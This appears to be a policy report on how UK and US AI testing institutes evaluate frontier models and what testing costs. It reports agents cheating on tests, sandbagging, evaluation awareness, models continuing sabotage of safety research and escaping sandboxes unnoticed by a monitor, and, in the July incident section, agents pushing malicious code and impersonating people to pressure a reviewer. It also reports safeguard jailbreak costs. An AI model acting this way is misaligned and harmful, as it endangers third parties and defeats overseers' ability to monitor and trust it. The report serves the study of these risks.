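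By May 2026 the best models were too capable for this method to measure well. Six of the tasks had estimated lengths of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the small token budget. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI can't find the task length at which a model starts to fail if the model never fails, so the calculated horizons for these two models are very uncertain.

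The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. Human time also doesn't always match difficulty for a model, since models find some quick human tasks hard and some slow ones easy. A horizon of several hours is reasonable evidence that a model can do substantial technical work unaided, but it is no evidence that the model would take on such work without being instructed to.

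### Biology and chemistry

AISI can let a model attack a simulated company, but nobody could responsibly ask one to help make a real biological weapon to see whether the weapon worked. Testers use substitute tests, none of which fully reproduces the real danger.

The quickest method is to test the model with expert questions. Specialists write questions about practical laboratory work, give them to the model and to human experts, and compare the scores. CAISI did this in the 2024 joint tests. Such questions can show that a model can provide information a novice lacks, but a novice may not know what to ask or may misunderstand a correct answer.

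Institutes also test models on practical computer tasks. On 26 October 2026, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* introduced ReproBAIT, which tests whether coding agents can recreate published biological AI tools from limited information. AISI built the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. Some developers of these tools publish only part of their methods or data, to protect their profits or to prevent misuse. If agents can recreate the tools anyway, withholding details will give much less protection than these developers expect. AISI expects agents to get better at this as their coding and research skills improve.

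CAISI recently advised the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of chemistry questions and the first result of a research agreement the two made in February 2025. Sehwag (2026) explains in *Introducing DualChem* that the same chemical knowledge can serve legitimate research or an attack. The test therefore examines both how much help a model gives and whether it recognises harmful intent, which makes it partly a capability evaluation and partly a safeguard evaluation. A model could avoid every harmful answer by refusing all chemistry questions, but it would then be useless to chemists, so testers need to count unnecessary refusals as well as dangerous answers.

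Human uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model, come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm. In 2025, the organisation Active Site ran one such trial with novices in a laboratory and found no clear benefit from the models. A common explanation was that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily learn from text.

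Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for another explanation in the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If wrong advice held the novices back, newer models have already removed part of the obstacle, but better text might not help them much if what they lacked was practical skill.

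*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on people's inexperience in the laboratory. Both articles come from SecureBio and share an author, so they are not independent. Better advice is only indirect evidence that novices would do better in the laboratory. Another trial could settle whether they would, but it would take months of laboratory work, and developers would probably have replaced the models by the time the results came out.

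### Testing safeguards

In a safeguard evaluation, testers usually start with the product as customers will get it, with its protections on. They then try to get help that the model is supposed to refuse, and record how much time, skill and money it takes. Testers with enough time can usually find some weakness, so a pass or fail result would be almost meaningless. It is more useful to know whether they can exploit a weakness repeatedly or only once, and whether it opens up one forbidden topic or many.

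FAR.AI, a private research group, measures the effort needed to break a model's safeguards in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while the testers did not break the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Dollar figures are easy to compare, but the failed attacks are weaker evidence than the successful ones, because other testers or a larger budget might have found a way.

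AISI says its safeguards work is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers make their systems more secure. The work with developers has produced the clearest public evidence that government testing changes products. OpenAI and Anthropic described the results on the same day, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), respectively.

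CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and other software for a user. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

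AISI focused its testing of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 on safeguards against biological misuse. Over several rounds, it found more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters. These changes took more than a day, and AISI kept testing the safeguards as OpenAI revised them.

AISI had unusually good access. It used helpful-only versions and could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. Burges Salmon also mentions live signals from the filters. This information shows testers which layer of protection stopped a request and which one almost let it through. Outside attackers lack it, so they would probably have needed longer to find the same faults. The number of faults found is therefore a good sign that the access was useful, but a poor measure of how easily a criminal could have misused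 the product.

Anthropic gave the institutes its systems at several stages of development. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that they also received versions not available to the public, internal security information and data from Anthropic's filters. Their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. CAISI said both companies had made concrete security improvements as a result of its work with AISI.

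Most of the public detail comes from the companies, which had good reason to present the work as a success. The quick repair of ChatGPT Agent is the easiest claim to interpret, because CAISI could check whether its demonstrated attack still worked. The broader changes are harder to judge. Fixing a dozen weaknesses could make misuse much harder, or attackers might find another weakness just as easily. The companies' accounts don't give a comparable measure of how much effort an attack took before and after the changes.

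GPT-6.2 Astra is a more recent example of a developer strengthening safeguards after a government test. AISI tested a pre-release version on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November 2026 with its cyber safeguards off, and OpenAI published its safety document for the model on 17 November. According to Thesis9, OpenAI said it had launched the model with tighter limits on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for customers who wanted fewer restrictions. It also continues to monitor those customers. OpenAI had already been preparing for a model this capable at hacking, so AISI's result may have confirmed a decision the company had largely made.

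## Why test results can mislead, and the risks of testing itself

Officials who read an institute's test results might infer from a high score that a model is dangerous, from a low score that it is safe, or from good behaviour in a test that it will behave well in use. The first inference is the strongest, because a model can't complete a hard task without some ability to do it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats each success as a lower bound on what the model can do. But a model can fail a test for many reasons besides lack of ability, and one that behaves well in a test may behave differently in circumstances that the test didn't reproduce.

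### When a high score overstates the danger

A high test score is limited evidence of how a model would perform outside the test. If a model answers 60% of a set of hacking questions correctly, testers can roughly predict how it would do on more questions of the same kind, but not in a different setting. For example, Mythos Preview's takeover of a simulated company network is better evidence of how it would do against badly defended networks than against ones with a security team.

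Models can also score by cheating, which means reaching the answer in a way the testers didn't intend. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It searched for cheating with an automated monitor, which staff checked against examples they had found by hand. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its count as a minimum. Any cheating that testers miss inflates the score for the skill they meant to measure.

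Some cheating takes considerable skill, though. In one hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the systems running the test. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The model would have scored zero on the task, a poor guide to its hacking ability.

### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

Poor elicitation and small token budgets lower scores. Testers can reduce these errors by trying several set-ups and raising the budget until the score stops improving. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. This leaves more computing time for the uncertain tasks, but extra attempts won't help if each one is too short for the model to finish.

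A test can also leave out help that a real attacker would have. AISI's cyber ranges measure what a model can do alone, but a criminal could step in when the model gets stuck. A model that stalls a third of the way through an attack might finish it with one hint from a mediocre hacker, so its score would understate the danger from the two working together.

The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would matter most where a score triggers a decision. Suppose a developer adds stronger safeguards to any model that solves at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that could solve 70% but deliberately stopped at 45% would reach customers without those safeguards. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* describes research in which frontier models recognised tests and adjusted their performance to resemble weaker systems.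 This suggests that sandbagging is possible, but it isn't evidence that a model has sandbagged in an institute's tests.

AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, where one team hides a problem in some models and another team tries to find it. One general approach is to fine-tune the suspect model on a few correct answers. If its score then rises far more than such brief training could explain, the model probably already had the ability.

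### Evaluation awareness

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the model may mention this recognition in its written reasoning, or the recognition may show up only in the model's internal activity.

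Testers find it hard to remove every clue. In April 2026, AISI described running the open-source AI agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Evaluation awareness causes the most trouble in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as intended when it has a chance not to. In April 2026, AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In some tests, it gave models research tasks and watched for unprompted sabotage. In others, it presented a sabotage attempt already under way and recorded whether the model continued it. AISI found no unprompted sabotage in any model. Mythos Preview continued existing sabotage 7% of the time and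 Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 4% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI listed models' growing awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of these results.

The limit had become more serious by December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) drew on tests of several unreleased models, including a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the runs in one test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure doesn't measure how often the model was convinced or changed its behaviour as a result.

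Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, it would take about 40 of 1,000 runs for real and misbehave in about two of them. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%, one twenty-fifth of the rate in ordinary use. With only 100 runs, they would have roughly an 80% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

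That example assumes that suspicion completely changes how the model acts. A model could instead suspect a test and behave as it otherwise would, which Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles. Anthropic tried to measure whether awareness affects Claude's choices by having an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity review transcripts of automated audits, and a judge score each one. The model's sense of being tested appeared to shape a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell whether awareness made the model look better or worse.

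Testers with access to a model's internals (white-box access) can measure the effect more directly through steering, in which they weaken the internal signal associated with being tested and see whether the model behaves differently. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access because some awareness never appears in the written reasoning. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites Mythos as a recent example. The search for hidden backdoors is another reason to give evaluators white-box access.

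Written reasoning is also becoming less useful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this could probably also consider, without leaving a record, whether it was being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the findings, that some of the properties that help people oversee models are weakening faster than they had expected.

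Evaluation awareness casts much less doubt on a high capability score than on good conduct in a test. A model asked to find a hidden flag in a practice network has little reason to doubt that it is being tested, but knowing this doesn't give it skills it lacks. If it breaks in by the intended route, it has shown that it can break into that network. Awareness could still lower the score through sandbagging or encourage a model to look for ways to cheat.

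### AISI's July 2026 incident

On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed an incident in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations while they were supposed to be solving a security challenge on simulated networks. The earliest of these actions dated from 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

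Press reports of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs match AISI's published incident report. They are also consistent with the count of nine runs in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which covers only Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
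| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of these actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Some later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs weren't independent.

The worst of these actions targeted an open-source software project. An agent submitted malicious code to it, then posed as several different people to push a volunteer reviewer into accepting the change. The reviewer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

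The test's permissive conditions included internet access, so the agents didn't break out of their sandbox. AISI hadn't told them what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents with the correct instructions overstepped too, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

AISI had already had a warning when it discovered the larger incident. A week earlier, on 21 July, it had published the case of the model that tried to reach its testing systems. In both cases, a model given a very difficult or impossible task used the internet in a way nobody had planned. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

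Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That seems unlikely, since AISI blames its own test design and monitoring. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. It also helped remove what the agents had left behind.

The company incidents that led to the EU's inquiries had different causes. In four cases described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of these cases but missed the fourth, from January, because it had overlooked some of the transcripts. Other testers may therefore have had accidents they don't know about. AISI has been auditing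 its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

### What the incident says about conduct in use

AISI researchers used simulated copies of the evaluation to examine whether Mythos 5 thought nobody could get hurt when it behaved badly, which might seem to excuse the behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its grounds for believing this were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Results for models from other developers were similar but less prominent.

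A model that suspects it is being tested can therefore behave worse as well as better. If it mistakes ordinary use for a simulation, it could do harm that it would otherwise have avoided. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Good conduct under the same suspicion deserves less weight, since the model may have behaved well only because it thought it was being tested.

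Later results are harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains why newer models behaved better. In September, however, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

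### The pause and the trade-off over realism

After discovering the incident, AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI announced that by 1 October it had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this as the first phase of the work.

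The pause lasted about two months, a long time when developers release models so often. AISI continued some testing, including of GPT-6 Astra before its September release. But an accident in one set of tests can still reduce what an institute learns about several later models.

Monitoring a test as it runs also has limits. In one experiment AISI reported in December, researchers asked models to escape simulated sandboxes while an automated monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. An institute shouldn't rely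 on such a monitor alone, and AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

The incident exposed a trade-off that better monitoring can reduce but not remove. Open internet access makes a cyber test more informative, but it lets a mistake reach people who never agreed to take part. Cutting off access protects those people but may make the test look more artificial, giving the model another clue that it is being tested. Clear instructions to leave outside systems alone should also make accidents less likely, but a criminal wouldn't give them, so the results would be a weaker guide to what the model could do in a criminal's hands.

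AISI no longer grants internet access by default, and staff have to justify each use. Simulations can replace some of the realism lost without it. Mythos 5 behaved in much the same way in replicas of the July evaluation, where it couldn't endanger anyone. But simulations work best when testers already know what they are looking for. AISI hadn't anticipated that its agents would try to manipulate real people, so it probably wouldn't have built a simulation with convincing people in it.

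### What outsiders can check

Most readers of a test result see only what the institute publishes, so they can't judge these problems for themselves. How much they can check depends on both the report and the model.

| Kind of result | What an outsider can do | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published test of an open-weight model | Download the model and run similar tests | Details of the set-up that the institute kept back |
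| Published test of a closed model on sale | Test the product with its safeguards on | Results from versions without safeguards |
| Published test of an unreleased version | Check whether the reported numbers are consistent | Nearly everything about the model's performance |
| Classified or unpublished test | Ask officials about it, if its existence is known | Whether the test was sound, and what it found |

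AISI publishes far less than it tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems, but by late October 2026 only six posts on AISI's blog named a specific model in their titles. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gave an older count of 22 models evaluated under anonymous labels and two detailed evaluations published. All 22 were vulnerable to jailbreaks, but a company choosing between products couldn't have used that finding to pick the safest. AISI's December results included a model identified only by the code name DERWENT. Anonymous results can show a trend across the industry while protecting each developer from criticism.

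American results are even harder to check. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, White House officials also refused to hand over key documents about the government's unpublished testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. If CAISI found a model dangerous and the White House disagreed, the public might never learn of the disagreement.

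There are good security reasons to withhold some results. Detailed hacking tests could help criminals assess and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology points out. A report on a weakness in a model's safeguards could help attackers if it came out before the developer fixed the weakness. Published test questions can end up in training data and spoil later tests. The last two reasons justify delaying a report or leaving out the questions, but not keeping the whole result secret indefinitely.

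The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details should stay classified, but objects that secrecy gives people who worry about AI no real assurance and lets others suspect that a company won approval through political favour. The same suspicion can arise when the government blocks a model. An institute could answer part of this objection by publishing how many attempts it ran and whether the developer had asked for anything to be removed, since neither detail would help someone carry out an attack.

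When an institute clears a report with the developer before publication, the developer can correct errors and point out details that would help attackers, but it may also want to remove findings that are merely embarrassing. An institute that relies on the company's goodwill for access to its next model has a reason to agree to those cuts. METR's practice of disclosing redactions makes this pressure easier to notice.

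AISI was unusually open about the July incident. It published a 35-page technical report, and Anthropic examined the transcripts of its own model and released a separate analysis. Readers could therefore compare accounts from two organisations with different interests, which is rarely possible for an ordinary test of an unreleased model. AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

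## Whether public testers can keep pace with the cost of frontier training

Incident reviews, live monitoring and tighter controls all cost money, and institutes have far less of it than the companies they test. Some critics conclude that public testers are bound to fall behind. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The cost of training a frontier model rises several-fold over a few years.
2. Institutes' budgets rise more slowly.
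3. The cost of an adequate test rises with the cost of training.
4. Public testers therefore fall further behind with each generation of models.

The conclusion depends on the claim about the cost of tests. A model may cost more to train without costing more to test, so an institute on a fixed budget could keep up with increasingly expensive models if each test stayed affordable.

### How fast training costs are rising

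According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown faster, by a factor of about five a year since 2020. Costs have risen more slowly because chips have improved, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year.

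In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates for individual models and finds a slower rise. By July 2026 the most expensive training run on the chart had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. That is roughly a doubling every year. At 3.5 times a year, the run would have cost about 65 times as much as GPT-4's.

Missing data probably explains part of the difference. The chart covers only models whose cost Epoch AI has estimated, so it would miss an expensive run that outsiders know little about. The estimates also count only hardware and energy, not researchers' salaries. But even the slower rate would make training 16 times as expensive after four years, so the claim about training costs holds.

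Developers' total spending on computing is larger still. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending presumably covers serving customers as well as training.

### What institutes have to spend

AISI has much the larger budget of the two institutes that publish most about their tests. In October 2025 its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. A footnote describes this as enough to "maintain current operations". Under those plans, AISI's budget would have bought slightly less each year as salaries rose, while training costs multiplied.

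A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October, but did not say over what period. If the government spread the money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, AISI's annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. That is a large increase for a public body, but at Epoch AI's rate of growth, training would become more than 40 times as expensive over three years.

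Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, about an eighth of AISI's budget by ABC News' comparison. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14%.

Congress has been considering a smaller increase. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously backed a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it until 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove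 the bill's cap on how many critical technical experts the centre could hire.

CAISI has unstable leadership as well as too little money. ABC News reports that in April the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director of CAISI. A larger budget would help CAISI recruit, but specialists may hesitate to join a body whose leadership changes so often.

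The European Commission's AI Office is harder to compare because its staff also enforce the law. Its 36-person unit for general-purpose models is much smaller than AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Outside experts could make up some of the difference, though the unit would still need staff who can judge the experts' work.

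All these bodies compete for staff with companies that can pay more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting excellent technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, but AISI couldn't easily match private offers. As an illustration, if a developer offered £500,000 a year, matching that for 100 people would take £50 million of AISI's £60 million.

Britain's budget has therefore risen more slowly than training costs, and CAISI's would still be small if Congress granted the whole request. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends the equivalent of AISI's annual budget on computing in about 18 hours. But AISI doesn't need to match that spending unless testing a model costs about as much as training one.

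### What one test costs

A tester runs a finished model and doesn't have to train it. AISI's longer hacking tests, in which a model tries to take over a simulated network, have allowed ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, or up to a billion tokens per test.

AISI estimates that a full-length attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so ten attempts cost about $850, or 85 cents per million tokens. The average is low, probably because a model working as an agent rereads the record of its work at every step, and developers charge much less for text the model has recently processed. At the fivefold price that The Decoder reported for Mythos Preview, the same ten attempts would cost about $4,250.

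More recent results imply similar costs. Ten median attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, would cost about $1,700. The table compares these figures with AISI's budget, assumed to be $80 million a year, and CAISI's $10 million. It also includes a deliberately high price of $25 per million tokens, with no discount for rereading.

| Item | Cost | Share of AISI's annual budget | Share of CAISI's annual budget |
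|---|---|---|---|
| Ten full attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 | $850 | 0.001% | 0.009% |
| Ten median attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra | $1,680 | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| Ten full attempts, Mythos Preview | $4,250 | 0.005% | 0.04% |
| A billion tokens at the high price | $25,000 | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| A training run costing $400 million | $400 million | 5 times the budget | 40 times the budget |

The $400 million is a round figure within the range on Poleg's chart. A developer could pay for about 94,000 of the Mythos tests with the same money.

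However, one test on a simulated network is only a small part of an evaluation. AISI's shorter hacking exercises can use more tokens. Giving a model five attempts of 50 million tokens each, the most AISI allowed Mythos Preview, at each of the 27 hardest tasks in AISI's comparison set would use 6.75 billion tokens and cost about $29,000 at the Mythos price. Most attempts would probably stop earlier, when the model found the answer. Testers also have to examine biology, safeguards and the model's conduct, and may need to repeat tests on a later checkpoint.

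If a full evaluation used 50 times as many tokens as the network test, it would cost about $210,000 at the Mythos price, and 20 evaluations a year would cost about $4.3 million. That would take up around 5% of AISI's budget but more than 40% of CAISI's, so CAISI would have to choose carefully which models to test thoroughly.

### Why tests grow more slowly than training

A rough calculation explains why testing is so much cheaper. The rule of thumb for the EU's training threshold counts six operations per weight and token. Running a model takes only about two. The number of weights cancels out in a comparison between them, so a billion-token test of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs this fraction of the computation used in training:

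(2 × 1 billion) ÷ (6 × 15 trillion) ≈ 1/45,000

A developer that wants to use 100 times as much computation in training might give the model ten times as many weights and ten times as much text. The same rule suggests that each token in a test would then take ten times as much computation, because the amount of training text doesn't affect the computation needed to run the model.

At Epoch AI's rate, training computation rises a hundredfold in just under three years. Better chips would cut the price of computation by about two-thirds over that time, leaving the test roughly three times as expensive. If training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, they would rise about 36-fold over the same period. These figures are not forecasts, because developers don't have to base their prices on their costs and may design models differently. But the figures make it unlikely that the price of a fixed test will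 rise nearly as fast as the cost of training.

The argument therefore fails if the same test remains adequate every year. Its supporters can reply that last year's test is no longer adequate, and AISI's results give that reply a good deal of support.

### How quickly models outgrow their tests

In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' time horizon for hacking, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

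The February estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software engineering, a related but broader skill, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. These results make rapid growth fairly certain, though both measurements use tasks that are tidier than most real work.

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task a model can complete grows almost sixfold in a year. Rising capabilities may therefore be a bigger problem for testers than rising training costs, because a test no longer distinguishes between models once they all pass it.

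This has already happened to AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the longest of which takes a human about 12 hours. AISI keeps the small token budget in this measurement so that it can compare new models with older ones, but the results understate what current models can do. When it removes the limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon.

The simulated networks have also become outdated quickly. AISI announced that two models had solved the much harder Zero Energy only about eight months after it reported the first completion of The Last Ones. AISI is building more networks and adding active defences to make them realistic. Designing each new network requires scarce security experts, and a single model release can make it obsolete.

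### The cost of human comparisons

Human comparison runs could become the most expensive part of this work. AISI still relies on estimates for most of its shorter tasks. To see what fuller timing might cost, suppose testers time three experts on each of 20 tasks at the limit of what models can do, and pay them £150 an hour. The wage and the number of tasks are invented. The tasks start at 12 hours long and lengthen at AISI's February rate.

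| Time from now | Length of each task | Cost of timing 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 hours | £108,000 |
| One year | About 70 hours | £630,000 |
| Two years | About 410 hours | £3.7 million |
| Three years | About 2,400 hours | £22 million |

AISI could afford the first two rows and possibly the third. The fourth would cost more than a third of a £60 million budget, but time would be the bigger obstacle. A 2,400-hour task would take one expert more than a year of full-time work, and the models it was meant to measure would be out of date by then.

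Testers could time teams of experts instead of individuals, or time parts of a task and add them up, although adding up the parts would miss the difficulty of keeping a long plan coherent. AISI could also rely more on estimates. It values human timings because they measure difficulty more objectively than the alternatives, so rising costs would probably make its measurements less certain rather than end testing.

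Laboratory trials with novices have a similar problem, because people do not learn faster and cells do not grow faster when models improve faster. An institute could pay to run several trials at once, but this would not produce results any sooner.

### What it can cost to find a model's limits

Standard tests give each model a fixed budget, but testers may have to let a model work on one hard problem for much longer to find the most it can do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to prevent forgery by quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage.

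HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. A short test on textbook codes would probably have given little hint that the model could break HAWK. The $100,000 is about 24 times the cost of the Mythos network test and equals 1% of CAISI's annual budget. CAISI could afford an effort like this occasionally, but ten on each of ten models would use up its whole budget.

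A failed attempt would also be hard to interpret. If the model had found nothing after $100,000, testers wouldn't have known whether HAWK was sound or whether another $100,000 would have broken it. The search has no natural stopping point, so an institute needs some other way to decide how much is enough.

One sensible limit on testing budgets is the amount a plausible attacker would spend. Testers worried about petty criminals can stop early, because few such criminals would risk $100,000 on a search that might find nothing. A hostile government could spend many times that sum, and no institute could match it on every model. An institute could still match it on a few problems where a discovery would matter most, such as the codes that protect banking or military communications.

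Long searches are worthwhile on cheaper models too. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW found that an agent based on the cheaper GPT-5.5, when given more time, often matched or beat Mythos Preview at a lower cost. Testers who move on to the newest model may therefore miss what someone could do with an older one given more time.

### Time and staff

Testers may run out of time before they run out of money. Between 1 September and mid-November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released seven models, an average of one every 11 days: Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the model that Anthropic sells as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The count excludes Google, xAI, Meta and every Chinese developer.

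If each of the seven needed ten technical staff for four weeks, together they would take 280 person-weeks of work. Over 11 weeks, that would occupy about 25 people full time. AISI could manage that with a quarter of its technical staff, although many of the others work on research, safeguards or tools.

However, releases are not evenly spaced. Three of the seven models came out on 22 September, and testing all three during the same four weeks would take 30 skilled people. An institute that hires for the average load will be short of staff in such weeks, but if it hires for the busiest weeks, it will need to find other work for the extra staff the rest of the time. Institutes can't easily postpone tests until they are less busy, because they get only a few weeks' access before each launch.

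Some models also need testing more than once, as AISI found with the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so counting launches understates the work.

Since the July incident, staff have also had to monitor runs live. At the median time per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 completions of Zero Energy would take about 185 hours of running time and GPT-6 Astra's 11 about 470. One person may be able to watch several runs at once, which would considerably reduce the staff time needed, but each run has to be watched for longer as models take on longer tasks.

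Classified work narrows the pool of testers further because it requires secure rooms and people with clearance. An institute can't borrow university researchers for a busy week if they aren't allowed to see the test questions.

### Shared tools and shared work

Institutes can save money by sharing software. Several already use Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that a common tool would also lower costs for new testing firms, though they note that maintaining it would take sustained government support. Sharing software does not reduce the number of experts needed to write new tests or interpret the results.

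Public computers could help institutes test open-weight models, which they can run themselves. Britain has committed £1 billion to expanding its computing for AI research twentyfold, according to DSIT's annual report. The House committee that backed CAISI's bill also voted to write into law the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme that shares computing and data with researchers. Neither programme exists mainly for safety testing. Public computers also cannot run a closed model unless the developer provides the weights, so institutes will keep paying the companies they test for most of their frontier testing.

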